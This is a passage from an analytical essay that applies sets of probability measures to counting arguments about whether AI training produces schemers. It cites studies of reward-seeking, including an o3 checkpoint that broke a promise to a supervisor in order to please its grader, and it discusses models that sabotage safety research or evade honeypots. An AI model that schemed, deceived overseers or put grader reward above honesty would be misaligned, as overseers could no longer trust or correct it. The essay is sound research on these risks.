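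Volume and description length are closely related. Suppose n bits specify a network and a certain behaviour depends on only L of them. The other n − L bits can take any values, so $2^{n-L}$ of the $2^n$ networks have this behaviour, a share of $2^{-L}$. A uniform measure over networks therefore induces a simplicity-weighted measure over behaviours. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made this point when arguing that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, apply the idea to real networks by estimating the volume of the region around a trained network in which behaviour stays similar. They interpret the negative logarithm of that volume as the network's information content.

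The last candidate is the chance distribution, meaning how often a training recipe produces each goal. If anyone knew it, they could ignore the others. Researchers have only partial theories of how training moves a model from its starting point, but these theories can count for or against the other candidates.

### The memorization parody

The clearest case of evidence removing a candidate is the parody argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which applies the counting style to ordinary machine learning. The example is a neural network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to answers is

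$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.10 \times 10^{430{,}100{,}828}.$$

The network trains on 992 problems. About $2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all 992 right, and they can give any answers to the remaining problems.

A uniform measure on those functions gives each unseen problem a 1/19,999 chance of a correct answer, so a typical function solves about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million unseen problems. Belrose and Pope tried to compute the share of functions that get more than half right, and the number was too small for standard high-precision software. Under this measure, practically every trained network should fail on new problems, but real networks learn to add.

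Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks can represent the bad functions, so the measure can't be saved by supposing otherwise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on other data. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%, while ordinary SGD on the same problem reached 98.5%. The bad networks were usually close in parameter space to the good ones, so SGD could have reached them but didn't.

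The set excludes the uniform measure over functions. That measure is false as a hypothesis about what SGD does. It is also no longer tenable as a credence, because we now know that SGD is biased toward functions that continue the pattern in the data, and no reasonable weighting of the remaining hypotheses averages back to the uniform measure.

Measures that favour simple functions belong in the set, since addition has a short description. Measures based on volume do too, with some qualification. Scherlis and Belrose found that networks which overfit occupy smaller regions than networks which generalize, as one would expect if SGD lands in regions roughly in proportion to their size. Other experiments seemed to conflict with this because randomly sampled networks that fit the training data did poorly on new data. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*,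 noticed that the conflicting experiments had used different amounts of training data. They estimated how many binary networks reach each combination of training and test accuracy, and found that the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows. Volume is therefore a poor guide to what training produces when there is little data but seems to be a better one when there is a lot, which would strengthen the case for using it for large language models if results on binary networks carry over.

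The parody is much weaker evidence against uniform measures over goals than against uniform measures over functions, although Belrose and Pope consider the two arguments structurally identical. The evidence against uniformity over functions is that trained networks solve new problems. A schemer that understood its situation would solve them too, since failing at addition wouldn't help it gain power. The observation is about equally probable whichever goal the network has, so conditioning on it hardly changes the relative weights of goals. Several commenters made versions of this reply, and it seems right. But uniformity over a list written without looking at training has already failed badly once, so defenders of uniformity over goals need to explain why their list should do better.

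Another exchange in the comments comes closer to testing goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing AI to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead. When they moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of training episodes, the AI learned to go for the coin. A commenter observed that astronomically many strange goals also fit those few episodes, and the AI learned none of them. That is good evidence against any fine-grained uniform measure for AIs like this one. The reply was that this AI can't scheme. In an AI that could, strange goals would all lead to the same good behaviour, so moving the coin wouldn't expose them. The result therefore settles little about the AIs in the counting argument, which understand that they are in training.

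### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Evidence about more capable models comes mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and an automated grader scores the results. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents describing the grader's preferences, with opposite preferences for each copy, then gave both copies the same task. They gave the models these beliefs through training instead of the prompt because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

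They applied the method to saved checkpoints from an RL run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish its work only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also became more likely during the run to side with the grader over users or developers, while how it weighed the other authorities against each other changed little.

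For a recipe like this one, measures that give much weight to training saints and misgeneralized non-training-gamers become harder to defend, since neither class acts on what a grader will reward. The uniform measure over Carlsmith's four classes gives these two half the total weight. If, to simplify, the evidence ruled both out, the probability of a schemer would rise from 0.25 to 0.5 under that measure, and from 0.97 to about 0.99 under the uniform measure over the hundred made-up goals. This leaves open how to divide the remaining weight between reward-seekers and schemers. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to cover both a model that wants approval for its own sake and a model that wants it to protect some other objective, and either model would break the promise.

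The effect may also depend on how the model is trained. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checkable rewards. One attempt on one model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to use a single measure over goals for all trained AIs.

Other researchers are working on why RL makes some traits more common. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, gives the change in a trait's average level. Where each possible action has a fixed trait level s, and an update multiplies the action's probability by a factor proportional to w, the change is

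$$\Delta \bar{s} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, s)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The trait spreads if training reinforces the actions that have it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a test on a very small policy, essentially a table of probabilities for a finite number of actions. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the trait was correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, and the equation closely matched the curves.

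If this is extended to goals, with scheming as the trait, the covariance would be zero if every candidate goal earned the same reward at every stage of training. Selection would then leave the shares of schemers and non-schemers unchanged, however many goals each group contained. On this account, the outcome depends on how common each kind of motive is before RL and whether it earns more reward during training. Neither depends on R, the count ratio, in any obvious way. A defender of the counting argument who accepts this account therefore needs a separate argument that the kind of motive with more possible goals is also more common before RL.

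*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore how much the starting frequency of reward-seeking can matter. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. The AI's skill at each style of reasoning improves faster the more it uses that style, and improvements carry over to similar training environments. Reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training covers enough different environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments it takes, along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot. The result requires reward-seeking to have an average skill advantage and to transfer between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker at all. If the result holds up, a measure built only from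 starting frequencies is inadmissible for very diverse training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* puts more emphasis on the starting model, describing "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Either way, measures that ignore both the starting model and the environments, including uniform ones, look weaker.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce the Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework that formally describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it empirically on several RL pipelines and models, and they argue that measurements let researchers compare and test the qualitative arguments that dominate the subject. So far, the framework is more useful for testing proposed goal measures than for finding new ones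 to add to the set. A proposed measure implies that certain traits will spread under a given training recipe, and researchers can now look for the pressures that would make them spread.

Training data also affects which values a model shows. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, tracked the values that Olmo-3-7B-Instruct shows during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Safety-related values increased in the first part of this stage and decreased in the second, when the model learned from preferences between pairs of answers. The researchers predicted the changes in the second part from the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741. A measure that depends only on the goals, such as one based on description length in a fixed language, can't reproduce this, because it would be the same for every dataset. But a schemer would show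 whatever values served its goals, so the finding is less direct evidence about hidden goals.

Judgement can also count as evidence, as the curry example suggests. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* rates fitness-seekers as more likely than "classic schemers", AIs with unified motives that could be satisfied only by controlling the whole world's resources. Anyone who trusts that assessment has a reason to drop the measure that gives schemers 0.97. But nobody has counted runs to support the assessment. Carlsmith also worries that the people around him influence his view, and that worry applies to any expert in a small field.

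### Is the boundary as arbitrary as a single measure?

Most of this evidence makes a measure less plausible without contradicting it. A set has to include the measure or leave it out, so someone must decide how implausible a measure has to be before it is left out. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a defence of indeterminate beliefs, raises the obvious objection that if choosing one number for a probability is arbitrary, choosing two numbers for the ends of an interval hardly seems better.

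The post concedes that any exact boundary is somewhat arbitrary, because our reasons for belief are vague in the way that words like "bald" and "heap" are. Some values are neither clearly inside nor clearly outside the interval, so a precise set represents something that has no precise boundaries. But having to make some arbitrary choices doesn't justify making all of them arbitrarily, and choosing a set requires fewer than choosing a single measure.

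In the schemer case, someone who averages the three made-up measures gets 0.57 and concludes that a schemer is more likely than not. Slightly different weights would give 0.48 and the opposite conclusion. Someone who keeps the interval from 0.25 to 0.97 draws neither conclusion. That remains so if they switch from four classes to six, which lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.17, or list schemer goals by deadline, which raises the top to 0.997. The person with one number has to answer every question of this sort, even when the answer depends on arbitrary choices such as the weights.

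The reply fails for questions whose answers depend on exactly where the boundary is drawn. For example, the probability of a schemer is at least 0.2 under every measure in the set if there are four classes, but not if there are six. The choice of boundary then settles the answer as arbitrarily as a single number would. Calling the boundary vague doesn't help unless the person also treats the answer as unsettled, accepting a claim only if it holds under every reasonable way of drawing the boundary. "Reasonable" is vague too, and the post's author doubts that vague norms have any perfectly accurate formal version.

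If compatibility with the evidence is objective, as Vallinder assumes for the sake of argument, the strict rule leaves no choice about which measures belong in the set, and leaving out an odd one is a mistake. The set would then be far larger than the five constructions suggest. It would include measures that nobody has proposed, such as one that gives nearly all its weight to an AI that seeks reward so that the laboratory staff get raises, because very little evidence about training bears on that goal specifically. Vallinder argues that sets this large make it almost impossible to learn from experience, so a person who wants to learn has to use their judgement to leave out some measures and accept that the boundary is partly their own choice.

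## How wide the probability interval for scheming becomes

Nobody can judge infinitely many measures one at a time, so statisticians usually set the boundary with a rule. They pick a base measure and admit every measure close enough to it, so they must choose a definition of closeness and a maximum distance. Miranda, Montes and Destercke (2019), in *A Unifying Frame for Neighbourhood and Distortion Models*, compare several of these sets, called neighbourhoods, and note that they suit robustness analysis because they need very few parameters.

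In an illustrative case with 99 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal (R = 99) and a base measure that gives every goal the same weight, the base probability of a schemer is 0.99. The ratio is made up, since nobody knows how large R is for real AIs or even how to list the goals. The case also favors the counting argument, because it uses the base measure that the strict version of the argument relies on.

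### Limiting how far the weights can move

The density-ratio class contains every measure whose relative weights for any two goals differ from the base measure's by at most a factor k. If p is the base measure and q is a member of the class, then for any two goals g and h

$$\frac{q(g)}{q(h)} \le k \times \frac{p(g)}{p(h)}.$$

Since g and h can swap places, the ratio also can't fall below 1/k times its base value. With k = 1, the class contains only the base measure. DeRoberts and Hartigan's *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* defined sets of this kind as all the measures between a lower measure and an upper one.

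The interval for scheming follows in a few steps. Give the non-schemer goal a weight of 1. The base weights are all equal, so each schemer goal can weigh anything from 1/k to k. There are R schemer goals, so their total weight lies between R/k and Rk, and these are also the lowest and highest odds of a schemer. Converting odds to probabilities gives

$$\underline{P}(\text{schemer}) = \frac{R}{R+k}, \qquad \overline{P}(\text{schemer}) = \frac{Rk}{Rk+1}.$$

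In other words, k limits the ratio $w_S/w_N$ of average probabilities in the odds formula.

Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, give a more general formula, in which a function l sets the smallest weight each possibility can have and a function u the largest. For an event E with complement $E^c$, the lower probability is

$$\underline{P}(E) = \frac{\int_E l}{\int_E l + \int_{E^c} u}.$$

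The upper probability has the same form with l and u swapped. Setting l to the base measure and u to k times the base measure gives the two formulas for a schemer. The general version also allows different limits in each direction. If someone thinks training might disfavour schemer goals by a factor of up to a, and might favour them by a factor of up to b, their interval runs from R/(R+a) to Rb/(Rb+1).

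For R = 99 and equal limits in both directions, the intervals are:

| k | Odds of a schemer | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 9.9 to 990 | 0.908 to 0.999 |
| 99 | 1 to 9,801 | 0.5 to 0.9999 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 to 990,000 | 0.0098 to 0.999999 |

With k = 10, a schemer is still very likely under every measure in the class, but with k = 10,000 the interval covers almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

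The interval is symmetric in log-odds, running from log R − log k to log R + log k. On the probability scale it looks lopsided, because a base probability of 0.99 leaves little room above it. At k = 99 the lower end has dropped by 0.49 and the upper end has risen by less than 0.01, although the odds have changed by the same factor at both ends.

The claim that a schemer is more likely than not is robust exactly when k is below R, because the lowest log-odds are then above zero. So in this class, the count still determines how large a bias against schemer goals the claim can withstand. A hundredfold bias would overturn the claim when R = 99, but not when R is a million.

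The probability of a schemer reaches its lower bound only if training penalises every schemer goal as heavily as allowed. Suppose k = 10,000 and training gives 98 of the 99 schemer goals the smallest weight allowed, but treats the remaining one as well as the non-schemer goal. The probability of a schemer is then about 0.502 rather than the lower bound of 0.0098. A bias that varies from goal to goal will often leave a few schemer goals unpenalised, and this becomes more likely as the number of schemer goals grows. Carlsmith's remark that more Chinese restaurants means more variation in quality follows the same logic. To get near the lower bound, training has to penalise something that all schemers share whatever their goals, such as the extra reasoning about when to behave.

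### Setting some weight aside

The contamination class contains all mixtures (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the base measure and Q is any measure whatever. Q can give a schemer any probability from 0 to 1. If s is the base probability of a schemer, the interval therefore runs from

$$(1-\varepsilon)s \quad\text{to}\quad (1-\varepsilon)s + \varepsilon.$$

The interval's width is always ε. With s = 0.99, the interval runs from 0.891 to 0.991 when ε = 0.1, and from 0.495 to 0.995 when ε = 0.5.

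This class fits someone who trusts the count up to a point and has no view at all about what happens if the count is misleading. With ε = 0.1, nine tenths of the weight follows the base measure and the remaining tenth can go anywhere, including entirely to a model that seeks reward so that the laboratory staff get raises. (At ε = 1, the class becomes the vacuous set, which contains every measure.)

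The number of schemer goals matters much less here than in the density-ratio class. As R grows, s approaches 1 and the lower bound approaches but never exceeds 1 − ε. When ε = 0.1, increasing R from 99 to a million raises the lower bound only from 0.891 to just under 0.9. When ε is 0.5 or more, no number of schemer goals makes it robust that a schemer is more likely than not.

Saturation happens because Q can put all its weight on one non-schemer goal, however many schemer goals there are. With ε = 0.1 and R = 99, the most extreme member of the class weights the non-schemer goal about 12 times as heavily as each schemer goal. With R = 1,000,000, the ratio is about 111,000. So if ε stays fixed, the class allows larger biases as R grows, whereas a density-ratio class with fixed k doesn't.

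Which of these is more sensible depends on how training works. If SGD picks goals more or less at random from the available ones, with moderate preferences among them, then a fixed k is reasonable and a large enough count should outweigh those preferences. But training may first select a general kind of motivation and only then a particular goal, as Bob might settle on Mexican food before looking at any restaurants. In that case the number of goals within a kind has little effect on which kind training selects, and a fixed ε is closer to the truth. Someone unsure which description is right could reasonably include members of both classes.

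Wasserman and Seidenfeld also discuss the total-variation neighbourhood, which contains every measure that differs from the base measure by at most ε on any event. Its interval is

$$\max(s-\varepsilon,\,0) \quad\text{to}\quad \min(s+\varepsilon,\,1),$$

so for s = 0.99 it runs from 0.89 to 1 when ε = 0.1 and from 0.49 to 1 when ε = 0.5. It contains the whole contamination class with the same ε, since mixing in another measure with weight ε can't change any probability by more than ε. Its lower bound also saturates at 1 − ε. The neighbourhoods respond differently to evidence, but before any evidence arrives, the total-variation and contamination intervals for scheming are nearly the same.

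### Mixing a count of goals with a count of classes

A set of probability measures can also come from disagreement about what to count. The base measure counts goals, and the main alternative counts Carlsmith's four classes of model. Because R is only a ratio, the made-up case could have 297 schemer goals and three others, one each for the training saint, the misgeneralized model and the reward seeker. The uniform measure over goals then gives a schemer a probability of 0.99, and the uniform measure over classes gives 0.25.

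Let λ be the weight on counting goals, with the rest on counting classes. The probability of a schemer is

$$0.99\lambda + 0.25(1-\lambda) = 0.25 + 0.74\lambda.$$

If λ can be anything from 0 to 1, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.99. The lower end happens to equal Carlsmith's own estimate, but he doesn't reach his figure by counting classes. Tighter bounds on λ give a narrower interval. For example, someone who gives counting goals between a tenth and half of the weight gets 0.324 to 0.62. Carlsmith's restaurant example suggests a range like this, but he gives no weights.

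As in the case with 97 schemer goals, the lower end doesn't respond to the count at all. Listing the lower bounds for all four kinds of set shows how differently they treat a growing count:

| Set | R = 99 | R = 9,999 | R = 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio class, k = 99 | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| Contamination class, ε = 0.1 | 0.891 | 0.8999 | 0.9000 |
| Total-variation neighbourhood, ε = 0.1 | 0.890 | 0.8999 | 0.9000 |
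| Mixtures of goals and classes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Arguments about what to count can also be restated as arguments about k. The uniform measure over classes gives a single non-schemer goal as much weight as all 297 schemer goals together, or 297 times the weight of each one. A density-ratio class around the uniform measure over goals includes this measure only if k is at least 297. At k = 297, the lower bound on the probability of scheming is 99/(99 + 297), which is again 0.25.

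Changing the level of detail works in the same way but requires a much smaller k. Splitting each schemer goal into ten versions raises the probability of scheming under the uniform measure from 0.99 to about 0.999. The original measure, with each schemer goal's weight split evenly among its ten versions, is still in the density-ratio class around the new one as long as k is at least 10. So k has to be large enough to cover any arbitrariness in the list of goals as well as any tendency of training to favor some goals over others. A value of k therefore means little unless the list is given with it.

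### A hundred steps of gradient descent

Carlsmith gives a hypothetical example in which R is enormous, with 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. Choosing uniformly among these goals would produce a non-schemer with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

He then supposes that each step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals by at least half, which is at least one bit of selection. A hundred halvings reduce 2¹⁰⁰ goals to one, so SGD would have an incentive to overcome the whole disadvantage if ending up with a non-schemer were worth 100 extra steps. A hundred steps is a tiny part of a very large training run. Carlsmith stresses that he made up the ratio.

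The example becomes a statement about k once the selection works against schemers as a class. Each bit of selection against them halves the odds of a schemer, so after b bits the odds are

$$\frac{2^{100}}{2^{b}} = 2^{100-b}.$$

After 100 bits the odds are even, and the corresponding measure gives each schemer goal 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the weight of a non-schemer goal. A density-ratio class around the uniform measure includes this measure once k reaches 2¹⁰⁰, where the lower bound R/(R+k) is exactly one half. The upper bound at that k is within 10⁻⁶⁰ of 1, because the class also includes measures that weight schemer goals more heavily by the same factor.

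The phrase "as a class" matters because a step can halve the space of goals without discriminating between schemers and non-schemers, in which case it removes half of each and the odds stay the same. The counting argument starts with goals that all earn high reward, so selection for reaching that level won't discriminate either. The 100 bits have to come from some remaining difference, such as slightly higher reward for one kind of model or an inductive bias against one kind. A long training run therefore provides plenty of room for selection against schemers but doesn't guarantee any. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage that produced more than 100 million rollouts, or attempts at tasks, over four weeks, but that number doesn't show in how many of them, if any, a non-schemer would have earned more reward than a schemer.

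Carlsmith thinks it plausible that SGD would favor a non-schemer even with substantial drawbacks, and he calls this a key source of hope. If so, k is very large, and we can infer little from the count alone, even if scheming goals outnumber the others 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. But counting goals can't test this claim, because it is about what training does to a model. Counting can't test any other value of k either, including the small values that keep the lower bound close to 1.

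### What evidence there is about k

Both an implicit prior and selection for behaviour can move the odds away from the count. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats an AI's motivations as the combined result of the two, and it places counting arguments in the prior, along with simplicity and speed. One commenter doubted that speed belongs in the prior, because slowness might count against a motivation only by lowering its reward. The post's author replied that some speed effects don't act through reward. For example, a network's depth limits how many computations it can do in sequence. The distinction doesn't affect the interval, because both kinds of effect multiply the odds and k has to cover their product.

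Some of these effects lower the odds of a schemer and others raise them. A schemer might lose reward or influence by spending effort on escaping or on deliberately doing poor safety research. It might also mistake a honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave that developers set up, for a real one, and then lose its influence through further training. But developers inspect models before release, and a schemer has a motive to pass that a plain reward-seeker may lack. To use invented numbers, if developers rejected nine in ten reward-seekers but no schemers, the odds of a schemer against a reward-seeker would rise tenfold.

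Carlsmith tries to estimate the simplicity advantage, the most familiar reason for thinking that training might favour schemers. He assumes that at most 1% of a trillion-parameter model represents concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most a million parameters, so a schemer that could do without one would save about a millionth of the model's capacity. He argues that the real saving should be much smaller, because a schemer also needs to understand honesty and reward to play along in training. Once the model has one of those concepts, making it a goal may take very few extra parameters. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning is larger than its simplicity advantage, but he is also tempted to think that both are negligible next to other influences.

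Carlsmith's fraction is a sensible measure if simplicity matters only because spare parameters help a model earn reward. If SGD prefers simplicity for its own sake, the fraction can be misleading. Under a measure that halves a goal's weight for each extra bit of description, a goal's advantage depends on the number of bits it saves, however small a share of the model they are. Picking out one of 10,000 concepts takes a little over 13 bits, so a group of goals that saved the equivalent of one such pointer would be favored by a factor of 10,000. That is the k in the last row of the density-ratio table, where the interval covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A difference that looks negligible next to a trillion parameters could therefore still make the probability of a schemer almost completely uncertain.

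Some research measures the kind of ratio that k limits, though for functions rather than goals. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard 2020) compares the probability that SGD finds a particular function that fits the training data with the probability of getting the same function by sampling parameters at random. Across a range of architectures and datasets, the two correlate "remarkably well", with smaller differences that depend on settings such as the batch size and the learning rate. This supports using random sampling as a base measure, but it doesn't show that k is small, because probabilities that vary over many orders of magnitude can correlate closely and still differ by a factor of 10 or 100 for particular functions. In the made-up case, a schemer is still very likely with a factor of 10 but not with a factor of 100.

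Before volume estimates can be applied to scheming, the region being measured has to be defined. Scherlis and Belrose define the region around a trained network in two ways. The looser definition includes any nearby network that has low loss on a dataset, and the stricter one includes only networks whose outputs stay close to the original's on all inputs. If the dataset comes from training, a schemer and a training saint both have low loss, so the looser region could contain both, and its volume would not give a separate weight to either. The stricter definition could separate them, but only if the inputs include some on which a schemer would stop pretending.

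Researchers can directly measure selection for behaviour they can see. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports an experiment in which a small language model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. After 100 updates, models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion on a separate test. At each update, the researchers calculated the ratio of an answer's probability after the update to its probability before. They used these ratios to predict the change in how often models followed wrong suggestions, and the prediction closely matched the measured change.

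Those ratios show how strongly training favours one answer over another. Scheming is much harder to study this way, because during training a schemer and a training saint would ideally give the same answers. To measure the bias against schemers, researchers would need either a difference between the two that shows during training, such as the length of their reasoning, or a way to look for the goal inside the network.

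Another way to get a value for k is to ask experts. In a procedure described by Wang and colleagues, an expert gives ranges of plausible probabilities, and the analyst chooses reasonable shapes for l and u and then finds the smallest class that fits the ranges. This is nearly circular if the expert gives a range for scheming itself. Someone who says that the probability is at least 0.25 in the made-up case has in effect said that k is 297, so working out k only restates their opinion. The expert would have to answer questions about something else, such as how much more often training produces the solution that needs less reasoning when two solutions are otherwise equally good.

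Rough knowledge of the bias doesn't narrow the interval much. Suppose R is 99 and researchers establish that training disfavours schemer goals by a factor between 10 and 1,000. The probability of a schemer then lies between 0.09 and 0.91. In Carlsmith's example, with R at 2¹⁰⁰, knowing that the selection against schemers is between 90 and 110 bits gives an interval from 0.001 to 0.999. Narrowing the range to between 98 and 102 bits still gives an interval from 0.2 to 0.8.

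The interval is wide because nobody has measured the bias for or against scheming to anything like this accuracy. Counting the goals more carefully would shift the interval's centre but wouldn't narrow it. In log-odds, the density-ratio interval extends log k on each side of its centre, whatever R is.

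## Claims about scheming that hold under every measure in the set

If every goal in group A is also in group B, no probability measure makes A more probable than B. Someone with no idea how strongly training favours some goals over others can therefore still compare the two groups. This holds even in the vacuous set, where the interval for each group taken alone runs from 0 to 1. Every schemer has a goal that reaches beyond the training episode, so scheming is at most as probable as beyond-episode goals under every measure. Evidence that puts an upper limit on the probability of beyond-episode goals puts the same limit on the probability of scheming.

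### Raising the chance of success

In the usual account of why a model would scheme, Carlsmith includes a condition that he calls adequate future empowerment. The model's goals must gain enough power later, with a high enough probability, to make playing along worthwhile. In a simplified version, a goal g motivates scheming if

$$q \times v(g) > c,$$

where q is the chance that scheming brings power to the goal, v(g) is what that power is worth to it, and c is the cost of scheming, a positive number. Take four made-up goals and a cost of 1:

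| Goal | Value of power | Chance × value at q = 0.1 | Chance × value at q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the Moon in solar panels | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| Preserve every species of beetle | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| Collect gold coins for a year | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Collect gold coins in this episode | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising q from 0.1 to 0.3 makes year-long coin collecting a motive for scheming. Any goal that motivates scheming at one value of q also does so at higher values, so raising q can't shrink the set of schemer goals or lower its probability under any measure.

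A goal measure covers only goals that earn high reward, and which goals those are can change with q. For example, a model that wants coins for a year might neglect the current episode, and so do badly in training, until scheming becomes worthwhile. The claim still holds if one starts with a fixed measure over all goals and then conditions on high reward. The odds of a schemer are then the weight of the schemer goals divided by the weight of the other high-reward goals, and a higher q can add goals to the numerator but never to the denominator. If the four goals have equal weights and the year-long one earns high reward only through scheming, the probability of a schemer rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

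How much the probability rises depends on the measure. It stays at 0 if the year-long goal has no weight, and rises to 0.99 if that goal has 99% of the weight and the episode-long goal has the rest.

The measure also has to stay the same while q changes, and in practice it may not. Developers who give an AI more autonomy raise its chance of success, but they may also train it differently. For example, Carlsmith describes giving a model a choice between coins in this episode and more coins over all time, before it understands that it is in training, and penalising it for choosing the latter. This training could lower the probability of scheming even while q went up.

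The formula also helps with a worry that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. If very many goals motivate scheming, the reward doesn't favor any particular one, so a model that schemes for paperclips may become one that schemes for staples. A model that expected this would gain less from playing along, which lowers q for every goal at once. If q fell so far that no goal met the condition, scheming of this kind would have probability 0 under every measure, however many goals there were. Carlsmith guesses that a paperclip-seeker that foresaw the change wouldn't play along unless some elaborate form of cooperation between AIs made it worthwhile.

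He also surveys other reasons for scheming. For instance, AIs might have similar values by default and so not care which of them ends up in power. Each extra reason can only add to the goals that lead to scheming, so it can't lower the probability of scheming under any measure. But he finds many of these reasons more speculative than the usual account and thinks they apply to fewer kinds of goal, so they may add very little.

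### When one set of options contains another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) applies the same logic to power. He considers an agent choosing between two branches of a decision tree, each of which offers certain lotteries (probability distributions over the final outcomes). If branch X offers every lottery that branch Y offers, X is at least as good as Y whatever the agent wants. An agent that picks at random when indifferent is therefore at least as likely to take X as Y, under any measure over its goals.

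To show that the agent is strictly more likely to take a branch that offers more, Tarsney assumes that the probability distribution over its goals treats all outcomes alike, gives some weight to every region of possible goals, and gives no weight to complete indifference. His credal set contains every distribution that meets these conditions, and he counts something as a convergent instrumental goal only if the result holds for all of them. If branch X's lotteries extend beyond branch Y's in every direction, the agent takes X with probability 1 under every distribution in the set.

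But most real choices involve trade-offs, and then the direction may not be robust. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Branch X lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other two equally likely. Branch Y lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5 and leaves the others at 1/5 each.

- An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the other two gets an expected value of 1 from X and 0.8 from Y.
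- An agent that likes only one outcome gets 0.5 from X and 0.6 from Y.

Some distributions in Tarsney's set put nearly all their weight on agents of the first type, and others on agents of the second. The probability interval for choosing X therefore runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Tarsney uses an example of this form to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

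Scheming is rarely a case of pure inclusion, because a model that plays along gives up whatever it could have achieved by acting on its goals openly, and it risks losing those goals. Tarsney expects his results to be most informative where agents have a good chance of nearly absolute power, since almost any goal benefits from that. Even then, the agent has to weigh that power against the drawbacks of seeking it and against what it could have without seeking it. His requirement that the distribution treat all outcomes alike also fits trained AIs poorly, because training rewards some outcomes and penalises others. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AIs will be close to random.

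### Pairing each non-schemer goal with schemer goals

Where neither group of goals contains the other, a claim about which is more probable needs some limit on how far their weights can differ. The limit can be fairly modest. Suppose each non-schemer goal n has its own group S(n) of R schemer goals, no schemer goal belongs to two groups, and each goal in S(n) is at least 1/k as probable as n. Then schemers are at least R/k times as probable as non-schemers:

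$$p(\text{schemer}) \;\ge\; \sum_n \sum_{s \in S(n)} p(s)$$

$$\ge\; \sum_n R \times \frac{p(n)}{k} \;=\; \frac{R}{k}\, p(\text{non-schemer}).$$

The first line holds because the groups don't overlap, and the second because each group has R members. The probability of a schemer is therefore at least R/(R+k), which is also the lower bound for the density-ratio class. The premise here is weaker, because the density-ratio class limits the relative weights of every two goals in both directions, while this premise only sets a minimum weight for each partner relative to its own non-schemer goal. A training saint can be a thousand times as probable as a reward seeker, as long as the training saint's partners are probable enough to meet that minimum.

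Without the ban on sharing, giving each non-schemer goal 99 schemer partners would not guarantee odds of at least 99 to 1 in favor of a schemer. Suppose the training saint, the misgeneralized model and the reward seeker all have the same 99 schemer goals as partners, and all the goals are equally probable. The odds of a schemer are then only 33 to 1.

The strict counting argument needs this premise, with R larger than k. This reconstruction of the argument is not Carlsmith's. Schemers can have almost any long-term goal, which supports a large R, but the argument also needs a reason to think that training doesn't penalise the partners too heavily.

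One natural pairing takes a goal that stops at the end of the episode and lengthens its time horizon. "Gold coins in this episode" might be paired with gold coins over the next year, the next decade or longer, provided the horizon is long enough to make scheming worthwhile. Carlsmith gives considerations for and against training favouring the short version. During training, a model may measure time in steps or tokens, which don't correspond neatly to the calendar time that defines an episode, and he thinks this makes goals that outlast the episode more likely. But training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about what comes later, and it penalises that concern whenever it reduces reward. His example is a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century.

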